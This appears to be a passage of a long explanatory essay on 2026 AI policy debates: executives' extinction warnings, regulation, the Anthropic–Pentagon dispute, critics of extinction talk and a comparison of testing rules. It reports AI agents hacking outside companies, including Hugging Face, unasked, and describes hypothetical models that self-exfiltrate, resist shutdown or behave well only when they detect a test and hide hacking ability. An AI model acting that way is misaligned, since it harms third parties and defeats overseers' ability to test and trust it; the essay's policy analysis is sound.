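Andreessen's claim that every bad use of AI is already illegal leaves out harm that nobody intended. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission. When AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests in the summer of 2026, no person had told them to. A victim could still sue for negligence, but prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone had committed a crime.

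His suggestion about defense has held up better. Anthropic gave Mythos first to companies that could repair the flaws the model found, although no law required Anthropic to do so. But the decision was Anthropic's, and a less cautious company with the same model could have sold it to everyone.

Existing antitrust law may even hinder companies that want to be cautious. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about pacing the development of frontier AI, and Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver. Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel." In the post that Constantin quotes, he argued that if they did not want superintelligence to exist, they could simply agree not to build it.

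But the Sherman Act, the main antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors to hold back a product. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The allegations are unproven, and each company remains free to slow down by itself, but the lawsuit shows that slowing down together carries the legal risk Amodei cited. Sacks is not alone in distrusting the request for an exemption. In the *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks without it.

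### How much regulation they accept

Almost all of these people would accept some rules. Andreessen asks government to work with companies on cyberdefense and biological defense. His business partner, Ben Horowitz, has written that there are plenty of appropriate regulations for AI. LeCun would regulate products that use AI, but not research. In an October 2025 episode that was otherwise hostile to people who worry about existential risk from AI, even the hosts of *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks helps present, repeatedly agreed that the risk is real.

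Sacks's own record is mixed. He was one of three officials who signed the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended testing frontier models for national security risks and enforcing chip export controls more strictly. That December, Trump told him to help draft a light federal standard that would override state laws. Leading the Future, a political group funded partly by Andreessen's firm, also campaigns for a single national standard. Yet five months after Trump's instruction, Sacks helped stop the voluntary testing order. He seems willing to accept government tests as long as they cannot become a requirement to get approval before releasing a model.

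Huang accepts fewer export controls than Sacks's plan recommended, and in 2025 he said that people who want AI to be safe should develop it in the open. But he signed the White House Accord, so Nvidia has until December 31 to hire an outside auditor. The auditor will have no power to stop a release.

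## Executives who warn of catastrophe while building the technology

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have all warned that AI could destroy humanity, and each runs a company that builds frontier models. Andreessen and Sacks suspect the warnings are a scheme to shut out competitors. Many people who share the three men's fear are puzzled, because someone who thought a technology might destroy humanity would not normally help build it. The three men's records differ a good deal, and what each was doing when he gave his warnings matters as much as what he said.

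### Sam Altman

"My worst fear is we cause significant harm to the world," Altman told a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023, at a hearing covered in Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* gives his full proposal for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* adds that companies would have had to test models before releasing them. According to SecurityWeek, he also wanted the agency to block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild," meaning copy themselves to computers their developer doesn't control.

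Altman returned to the Senate, then under Republican control, on May 8, 2025. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that he now called mandatory vetting before release "disastrous." When senators asked about technical standards from a government institute, a milder measure, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down."

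Altman's written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), has a short passage on safety but doesn't propose licensing. It gives more space to Stargate, a $500 billion data center project he had announced with Trump. It also predicts that artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that works at human level in many fields, will arrive during Trump's term. By his own forecast, the danger was closer than in 2023, but he asked for less protection from it. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) points out that the party in power had changed since then.

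He changed course again in 2026. In August, OpenAI said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. On September 12, four days after Coxon's resignation, Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. He said he would welcome federal standards but that OpenAI need not wait for a law, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But on September 29, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts.

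### Elon Musk

Musk incorporated his AI company, xAI, in Nevada on March 9, 2023. Thirteen days later the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, which he had signed. xAI had not trained any model yet, so a six-month pause would have given it time to catch up without setting it back.

His support for California's SB 1047 is harder to explain that way. On August 26, 2024, he wrote that it was "a tough call" but that the state "should probably pass" the bill, which would have put duties on xAI and its competitors, including OpenAI, which he was suing at the time. xAI's own practice was less strict than the bill's requirements. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without the safety report that other leading developers usually publish, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the omission.

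In September 2026 Musk quoted Amodei's call for a slowdown and added, "Dario is right." In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) presented this as a shock because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, but he had joined the best-known one. Musk also had a business reason to be friendly, since Anthropic was a major customer of his data centers (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*), although Anthropic might rent fewer computers if it trained fewer models.

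### Dario Amodei

In October 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. He has kept warning since then, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) he complained that the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had sounded like religion or science fiction and had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies among the dangers, just after authoritarian governments, and admitted that this was "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one.

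He has asked for stronger regulation over time. In 2025 Anthropic backed laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that transparency had "felt like all that was possible" but was no longer enough. He wanted regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with mandatory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

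*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues that companies need to slow down because of two developments. AI has begun to do much of the work of building the next AI, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The paper warns that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. It still holds that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense," because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but it argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

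But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." The essay also outlines a law that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. By then, Anthropic had already moved far toward self-improving AI. Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

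### Four explanations

Executives usually explain their position as a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all the companies slowed down but none gains by slowing down alone. Suppose an executive thinks that a race between five companies carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If he closes his company, the other four keep going and the risk falls to perhaps 19 percent, or rises if his was the most careful of the five. A law that slows all five might reduce it to 10 percent. Given those figures, he should lobby for the law and stay in business, which also helps him get a meeting with senators. If this is what drives him, he should support rules that hurt his own company and take whatever precautions he can without waiting for the other companies.

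Another explanation is fear of a particular rival. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly build advanced AI anyway and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." They founded OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI over differences with its leaders and founded Anthropic, and Musk, who had come to distrust OpenAI, founded xAI. Each time, distrust of the existing companies led to a new one building the same technology. Amodei also fears China, and writes that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

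Fear of the technology and fear of a rival often lead to the same behavior. But someone who mainly fears the technology would give up some of a lead to do safety work, while someone who mainly fears a rival would try to widen it. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that America give up some of its lead, though his company had been widening its own until then.

His word "undesirable" also suggests that neither motive is a full explanation. Someone who was merely trapped in a race would want everyone to stop. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks careful developers can make the risk very small. If he is right, building AI while warning about it is no stranger than running an airline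 while lobbying for safety inspections. People who think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, including some of his own employees, have no reason to accept that comparison.

One of the less flattering explanations is that executives warn of catastrophe because they would profit from the rules that follow. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives, believes Amodei is sincere. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he also argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, because the government would force competitors to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open models and concentrate power in his own company.

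A good way to check whether a proposal is self-serving is to look for clauses that would hurt the person proposing it. Amodei's plan has some. The government could block Anthropic's models as well as anyone else's, and a limit on self-improvement would first constrain whichever company had automated most of its research. But that limit would also make it harder for competitors to overtake the leader, so these clauses don't entirely rule out self-interest.

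The last explanation is that the warnings are publicity, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that talk of existential risk had increased hype and investment and found none. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development that followed caused the worry. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document describing its share sale to investors, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Companies have reason not to boast in a prospectus, because investors can sue over misleading statements. But lawyers also list even remote dangers there, so the warning is weak evidence of what the company's leaders believe.

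Pérez-Urbina found a subtler kind of salesmanship in texts by AI executives, who commonly admit a risk to introduce a proposal for more technology. Altman's 2025 statement fits this pattern well. He says that AI must be safe, then asks for more chips and power.

If warnings were mainly publicity, executives would adjust them to the audience, as Altman appears to have done. He proposed licensing when senators were worried, dropped the idea when they wanted to beat China, and called for caution again the week the public became alarmed. Amodei, however, kept warning through 2025, even though this made him enemies in the White House.

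### What the warnings have cost

Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence than essays, which anyone can publish, but several of the most important actions are ambiguous.

| Action | What it cost | Other reasons for it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back its first Claude model (2022) | A head start on ChatGPT | A small company with an untested product |
| Musk backed SB 1047 (2024) | New duties for xAI, had it become law | The same duties for OpenAI |
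| OpenAI opposed SB 1047 (2024) | Nothing; it avoided new duties | It said such rules should be federal |
| Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies (2025) | Sales in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, by its own estimate | Fear of a rival |
| Anthropic restricted Mythos (April 2026) | Sales to everyone outside a small group | Publicity, and blame if hackers had used it |
| OpenAI slowed Astra (August 2026) | Part of its position in the race | Its agents had just attacked other companies |
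| OpenAI put off its share sale (September 2026) | Money from public investors | Private investors were available |

Anthropic began making costly decisions before the public was paying attention. OpenAI's came after its agents had embarrassed it, which is at least as consistent with reacting to trouble as with acting on a long-held belief. OpenAI also had an alternative to the stock market, since it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September. Political spending is consistent with the table. Anthropic has given money to groups that campaign for AI rules, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given to one that campaigns against state rules.

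Karpf objects that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026), ten weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. The sale will also make later sacrifices harder, because people who bought into a company worth more than a trillion dollars expect it to grow quickly. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The table partly supports him, but it contains no case in which Anthropic stopped training a stronger model.

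### The dispute with the Pentagon

The best-known sacrifice an AI company has made for a principle had little to do with extinction. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The company wanted limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon refused any restriction on lawful uses. After the talks collapsed in February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The supply-chain designation that followed also discourages military contractors from using Claude. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, and Altman said it included similar limits.

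The courts have split so far. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

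The case shows that Anthropic will give up a customer to keep a promise, and that government can punish it for doing so. It also illustrates the collective-action problem, since a competitor took Anthropic's place the same night. But it doesn't show what a company risks by warning that AI could escape human control, because neither of the two limits was about that. Amodei does not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. That same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need them if their enemies had them first. In June he explained that his fear is a drone army that obeys unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse.

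Anthropic could also afford to lose the contract. The whole contract was worth less than 2 percent of the company's annualized revenue at the time, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart while the dispute was in the news. Pausing the training of frontier models would be a much greater sacrifice, because the company could lose its place in the AI race altogether.

### Authority and suspicion

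In 2023 Altman's double role made his warning more persuasive. People tend to believe someone who calls his own product dangerous, since he appears to be arguing against his interest. The law firm Pillsbury noted that senators from both parties, including Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrat Cory Booker, supported a federal AI agency at that hearing. Even then Quartz called Altman's request "a smart maneuver," reasoning that a company that expects regulation may as well help write it.

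By September 2026 many Republicans had come to doubt the executives' motives. On September 12, Amodei, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Representative Troy Downing of Montana, who once founded a software company, responded that any of them could stop the work "in their own shops, so there's something else going on there." *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) collects several such reactions. Brad Knott of North Carolina distrusted big companies that "want to leverage big government to suppress competition." Ralph Norman of South Carolina thought the subject too complex for Congress to act on before the end of the year. Trump called the idea that AI threatens humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president.

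Other Republicans favored action. Jay Obernolte of California, who chaired the House AI task force, said "the sooner we can act, the better," and feared "a Chernobyl moment." Mike Lawler of New York joined a Democrat in proposing standards that would let organizations identify and cut off AI agents on their networks.

The answer to Downing's question depends on the measure. Anthropic and OpenAI could let outside evaluators into their offices without anyone's permission, and both agreed to. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Sacks ignored this difference when he dared the two companies to slow down at once. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture." But a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would also fail that test if it feared what its competitors would do.

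Karpf shares the Republicans' distrust of AI executives but wants much tougher government regulation. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have power only because the law puts them there. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees at the next desk earn, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. In his November essay, Amodei made embedded evaluators part of his proposed law, which would address the objection about legal power but not necessarily the one about pay.

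The suspicion also falls on people who have no AI company to promote. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside the executives. Opponents who dismiss the whole argument as marketing don't have to respond to these other signatories.

### Who should make the decisions

In late November the argument turned to what AI executives want. On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people at Anthropic think humanity will hand some authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," and Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea." Neither man named Anthropic. Mills also described an old company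 slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that summed up Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box."

Amodei responded in a post the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the post, quoted at length in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes." He distinguished governing a society, which he would not hand to AI, from completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

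Most of the earlier remarks that Mills cites are about tasks, as Amodei says. In February, for example, Amodei told the *New York Times* that people should want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. The exception is a 2024 essay in which he imagined an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. He offered this as one possibility, not a plan, but it goes beyond tasks because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

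Amodei also accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning," according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He complained that they repeat slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Critics had been saying much the same about Amodei's own warnings for years. Amodei has a point about the products, since OpenAI and Meta are also building agents that work with less and less supervision.

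Some AI leaders worried privately that such talk would feed the public backlash against their industry. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible 2028 presidential candidate, had already taken up the theme that week. Citing the Book of Genesis, he said that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents." A voter can agree with him without believing that AI will ever try to take over, because the objection is to people who might willingly give AI power.

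## Two objections to leading with extinction

Some people who want AI regulated object to leading with extinction, for two different reasons. Researchers such as Emily Bender and Alex Hanna think the danger is imaginary and that talking about it protects AI companies. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes the danger seriously but thinks safety advocates have the wrong political strategy. Leicht might change his mind if a poll showed that extinction warnings win elections, but Bender and Hanna would need proof that superintelligence could kill everyone.

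### The case that extinction talk misdirects policy

On March 31, 2023, soon after the pause letter appeared, DAIR published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*. Those authors included Timnit Gebru, DAIR's founder, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Their 2021 paper had compared language models to parrots. The statement supported a few of the letter's requests, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype" (DAIR, 2023). It also criticized longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the distant future, for ignoring harm that companies were already causing. DAIR wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

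Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that DAIR circulated the statement again in May, after the one-sentence warning about extinction. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety replied that it would be reckless to ignore present harms and just as reckless to focus only on them.

That August, Bender and the DAIR sociologist Hanna published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in Scientific American. The harms they listed included wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. Kirkus Reviews summarized their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, as arguing that the bots will probably neither kill you nor save you.

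Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) give the fullest recent version of the argument in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, a November paper that treats fear of AI as a moral panic. The sociologist Stanley Cohen developed that idea in 1972 to describe how the press and politicians inflate a minor incident into a threat to society. In his account, experts then offer remedies, and the new controls outlast the fear. The usual target is an unpopular group, such as teenage gangs. Luccioni and LaCroix think the AI panic is unusual because the people spreading it run the companies that make AI.

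They argue that it helps those companies in several ways. While the public debates whether a future system might escape, fewer people ask who owns the training data, who does the badly paid work behind it, who is under surveillance or who pays for the electricity. If the problem is the technical one of controlling machines, the engineers who build them become the natural authorities. Remedies such as licenses and computing-power thresholds may also burden small developers more than large ones. Marc Andreessen raises the same objection to licensing, but the fight over California's SB 1047 is evidence against both versions of the complaint.

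Luccioni and LaCroix's best example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. They think that calling the agents "rogue" turned a company's security failure into a story about unpredictable machines. They would rather apply existing law on negligence, consumer protection and copyright, and add narrow statutes such as Colorado's on automated hiring. The report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings supports their reading. But a developer can be negligent even when its agent behaves in ways nobody intended, so a court could hold OpenAI responsible while regulators also worried about the agents.

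"Moral panic" implies that people are more afraid than the facts justify. Luccioni and LaCroix call superintelligence speculative, but they do not show that the chance of catastrophe is small. If it is anywhere near Evan Hubinger's 10 percent, moving some attention away from other problems would be sensible. Their evidence that AI is overhyped is also partly out of date. They cite a trial in which programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, but the trial used tools from early 2025, about a year before Claude Mythos.

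The present-harms case does not depend on the claim about hype. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, which comes from the same camp, argues that ending the hype would solve hardly any of the problems, because they stem from what people use AI for. For example, face recognition that worked perfectly would make mass surveillance easier.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Torben Swoboda and his co-authors, most of them philosophers, tried to state the argument precisely enough to test. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they push for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate toward the future, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI. The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. Together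 the premises imply that the talk is a distraction, but Swoboda and his co-authors think both are weak.

They found no evidence for the first effect. On the second, they accept that executives are prominent and that lobbying for self-regulation could distract people from current harms. But they think executives owe their influence to money and existing power. Tobacco and oil executives, for example, dominated policy debates for decades by playing down risks.

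On the third effect, they point out that companies react quickly to present harms that damage their brands. In February 2024, Google took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which its chief executive called "unacceptable." OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks, which it would have had little reason to do if fear of AI helped its business.

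Their main evidence for the fourth effect is that Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed the bill about catastrophe. They also cite Biden's order, which dealt with present harms too.

They argue that the second premise is false because attention is not a fixed quantity. They cite evidence that interest in AI ethics and funding for ethics organizations both held steady or grew while existential risk was in the news. But they concede some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to keep a system under control, so a regulator with a small budget might have to choose between them.

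The reconstruction is useful, but it holds critics to a stronger claim than they need, namely that extinction talk *causes* executives to dominate the debate. A critic could claim only that executives who are already powerful find the talk convenient, and most of the replies would not address that. The evidence is also mostly from 2023 and 2024, and it cannot show what Newsom or Biden would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter.

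### Distracted people and distracted institutions

Talk of extinction could distract institutions from immediate harms, because a Senate committee has only so many hearing days and an agency only so many lawyers. Sarah Myers West made this complaint in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, where she said that hypothetical risks distract "from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now." But experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that reading about existential risk does not make individuals less concerned about immediate harms.

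There is little sign of this in Congress. Only one of Chuck Schumer's nine forums had doomsday in its title, while others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. *The current bottleneck is political will* counts 40 of the 535 members as having publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent, but it has passed nothing comparable on frontier models.

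The White House Accord fits the critics' account better. Its four layers of control cover dangerous models but not workers, electricity or discrimination, and the executives who signed it backed data center expansion on the same day. Still, Trump had spent 18 months removing AI rules, so he probably would not have used the lunch to discuss labor rights even if Jacob Coxon had never resigned.

### Leicht's objections to the strategy

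Leicht writes for people who already take catastrophic risk seriously. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, published in February 2025, he argued that the methods of 2023 had stopped working. Back then, politicians knew that they didn't understand AI and were glad to have experts explain it, and the experts could describe the technology and the danger in the same briefing. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met safety advocates repeatedly and later hosted the first AI summit and founded a national safety institute.

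By 2025 officials thought they understood AI, and the experts had political reputations. Any aide could look up who had supported SB 1047. Leicht thought advocates now needed ordinary political leverage, but he saw problems with the three usual kinds. Voters approve of safety rules but rank them far below other issues. Neither party had adopted the cause. It was close enough to the Democrats for Republicans to punish it, but the Democrats barely defended it. And a bill can pass quietly with votes from both parties only if it is cheap, and strict limits on AI are not cheap.

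Some advocates hoped that calling their work "AI security" would help with Republicans. Leicht expected officials to notice that the same people were asking for the same things. Events in 2026 partly support his view. Testing did return as a cybersecurity measure, but only after a model had found real flaws.

In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, from May 2025, he warned that this kind of opportunism hurts advocates with both parties. Republicans can tell when a group that spent years asking for regulation suddenly starts talking about American supremacy, and Democrats will remember it when they return to power. He thought such a group would most likely fail to influence Republicans and still seem too right-wing to Democrats. He also thought advocates had helped to popularize the language of an AI race, which the administration then used to justify scrapping Biden's limits on chip exports. People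 who argue for candour give similar advice for a different reason. They object to hiding one's beliefs even when nobody notices.

But Leicht does not want advocates to take the extinction argument to the public either. He published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, shortly before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. He argued that a mass movement needs a demand that stays the same, while useful AI policy keeps changing. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different motives behind one goal, and it could not easily have moved them on to another. An AI movement that had formed in 2023 around a pause at GPT-4's level would have been obsolete within two years. Such a movement would also have no way to tell whether it was succeeding, because nobody can measure reductions in extinction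 risk the way road safety campaigners can count deaths and adjust their demands.

Leicht expected such a movement to drift toward more popular causes, such as anger at large companies. He also feared that organizing it would make genuine public concern look fake. In July 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and he thought they did so partly because opposition to the ban looked spontaneous. He was right to expect this attack, which David Sacks made after Coxon's resignation. But the White House announced its accord that same month, so the accusation seems to have done limited damage.

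Leicht prefers quiet compromise with industry and small groups with a narrow cause, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. In *A Coalition For The Future* he supported a deal in which safety advocates would get federal rules for frontier models and technology companies would get a federal law overriding many state AI laws. Present-harms critics would have good reason to object. States have passed most American laws on deepfakes and automated hiring, and if a deal overrode those laws in exchange for rules against catastrophe, institutions really would be trading one kind of protection for the other.

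His approach also needs companies willing to compromise. In May 2026 a few phone calls helped stop even a voluntary order. Leicht admits that when an industry refuses every compromise, it gives its opponents a reason to appeal to the public.

### The case for a broader coalition

In spring 2026, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, made the opposite case. Its *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March protest outside Anthropic's office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly earnest men with obscure signs. Meanwhile, opposition to data centers had become a national movement. According to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), the movement had blocked or delayed dozens of projects, partly because people were anxious about what AI would do to their jobs and daily lives.

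One proposal is for people worried about extinction to ally with people who have other concerns about AI. Extinction came last among the public's AI worries in a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, so it may need their support. Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centers are the issues that will bring crowds to a protest. He thinks these problems have the same cause, which is that a few investors and executives answer to nobody. He also thinks Congress will legislate on AI whatever happens, and that organized groups will shape the result. *We are fighting a shared battle* urges AI ethics and AI safety researchers to work together because they face the same companies.

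In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written online about existential risk. Transformer suggests that political organizing gives frightened people something better to do, which is plausible but hard to establish from one case. Another episode in the article, however, illustrates the guilt by association that Leicht fears. The Center for AI Safety hired the broadcaster John Sherman to reach the public and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he talked about burning down AI laboratories.

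The more serious problem is that allies may want different laws. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed banning new data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective," share its profits and keep it from raising electricity bills. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* points out that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective." Sanders talked at length about extinction when he announced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez also used "existential," but to describe deepfakes, immigration enforcement and electricity costs.

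A national ban on data center construction would slow the growth of computing power, which people who fear superintelligence also want. But companies could still train stronger models in the data centers they already have, and a town that rejects a new one may only move it to the next county. A company could also meet every demand about water, noise and electricity prices without making its models any safer.

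In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), Leicht observed that broad coalitions are good at stopping things, but that writing a law is harder. Musicians in Nashville and people who feared extinction had all opposed the ban on state laws without having to agree on anything else. He advised preparing sensible proposals before the public gets angry, because afterwards the state of the economy may matter more than the quality of the policy. He called the Sanders bill an ineffective version of a bad idea.

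Jobs may not mobilize people either. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments in several countries in which political arguments about AI's economic effects changed people's policy preferences but made them less likely to take political action. Even so, Transformer concluded that taking advantage of populist sentiment might be the only way for existential risk to get a hearing, since a strict law written quietly by experts looked even less likely.

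### One testing rule, three arguments

Suppose a senator introduces a bill whose main sentence forbids developers to release an AI model until it has passed a safety test. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed a similar rule, with risk assessments before release and outside scrutiny to protect public safety. Parents' groups, intelligence officials and people who fear extinction could all endorse the senator's sentence, but each group would need the sentence to mean something different.

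| | Extinction | Child safety | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | The few most capable, including those a company never sells | Any chatbot that children use, however small | Those best at hacking or weapons design |
| What testers look for | Deception, resistance to shutdown, self-copying, help with pathogens | Sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, emotional dependence | Hacking ability, help with weapons, weak protection against theft |
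| When they test | During training and before the company uses the model itself | Before children get access and after major updates | Before the public or foreign customers get access |
| Who sees the results | A regulator that can stop the work | Parents and the public | Security agencies |
| What happens if it fails | The company stops training and using it | The company keeps children out until it fixes the problem | The company limits its customers; the government may still use it |

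Only the child-safety version of the rule would cover a cheap companion chatbot that encourages a lonely 14-year-old to hurt himself, because the other two versions would not apply to so weak a system. The three versions would also differ on a frontier model that finds flaws in banking software and does exactly what its operators tell it. The national-security version would keep it from most customers and give it to the intelligence agencies, while the child-safety version would let anyone have it. People who fear extinction would want to know whether criminals could use it to kill on a large scale, but its obedience would reassure them.

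The third model is polite to children and scores badly on hacking, but it behaves well only when it recognizes a test. It would pass both the child-safety and national-security versions, the latter perhaps because it is hiding how well it can hack. Only the extinction argument gives officials a reason to fund the slow, difficult work of finding out whether a model is deceiving them.

The word "release" is the biggest problem. A company that used a powerful model only to automate its own research would never release it, so the senator's sentence would not apply. That exemption is fine for child safety, since no child would use the model, but for someone worried about extinction it covers some of the most dangerous systems. Leicht warns that heavy-handed rules can push companies to use their best models internally, and strict tests before release would give them a reason to do so. If parents'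 groups supplied most of the votes, they would have no reason to hold up the bill to close that gap.

Some present-harms critics would reject the bill altogether. In an opinion piece, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms in society, argued that testing frontier models does nothing for real safety and that companies would retest until they found a way to protect their profits. But Luccioni and LaCroix prefer narrow laws about particular uses, and the child-safety version comes close to that, so they might support that part.

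The senator could put all three versions into one bill as separate chapters. Every ally would then have something to vote for, but the bill would also be open to attack from every opponent, as Biden's order was. Leaders who needed a quick agreement could drop the chapter on extinction and keep the one on children, which would be easier to pass but does not regulate the training of frontier models.

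## Whether extinction warnings move the public

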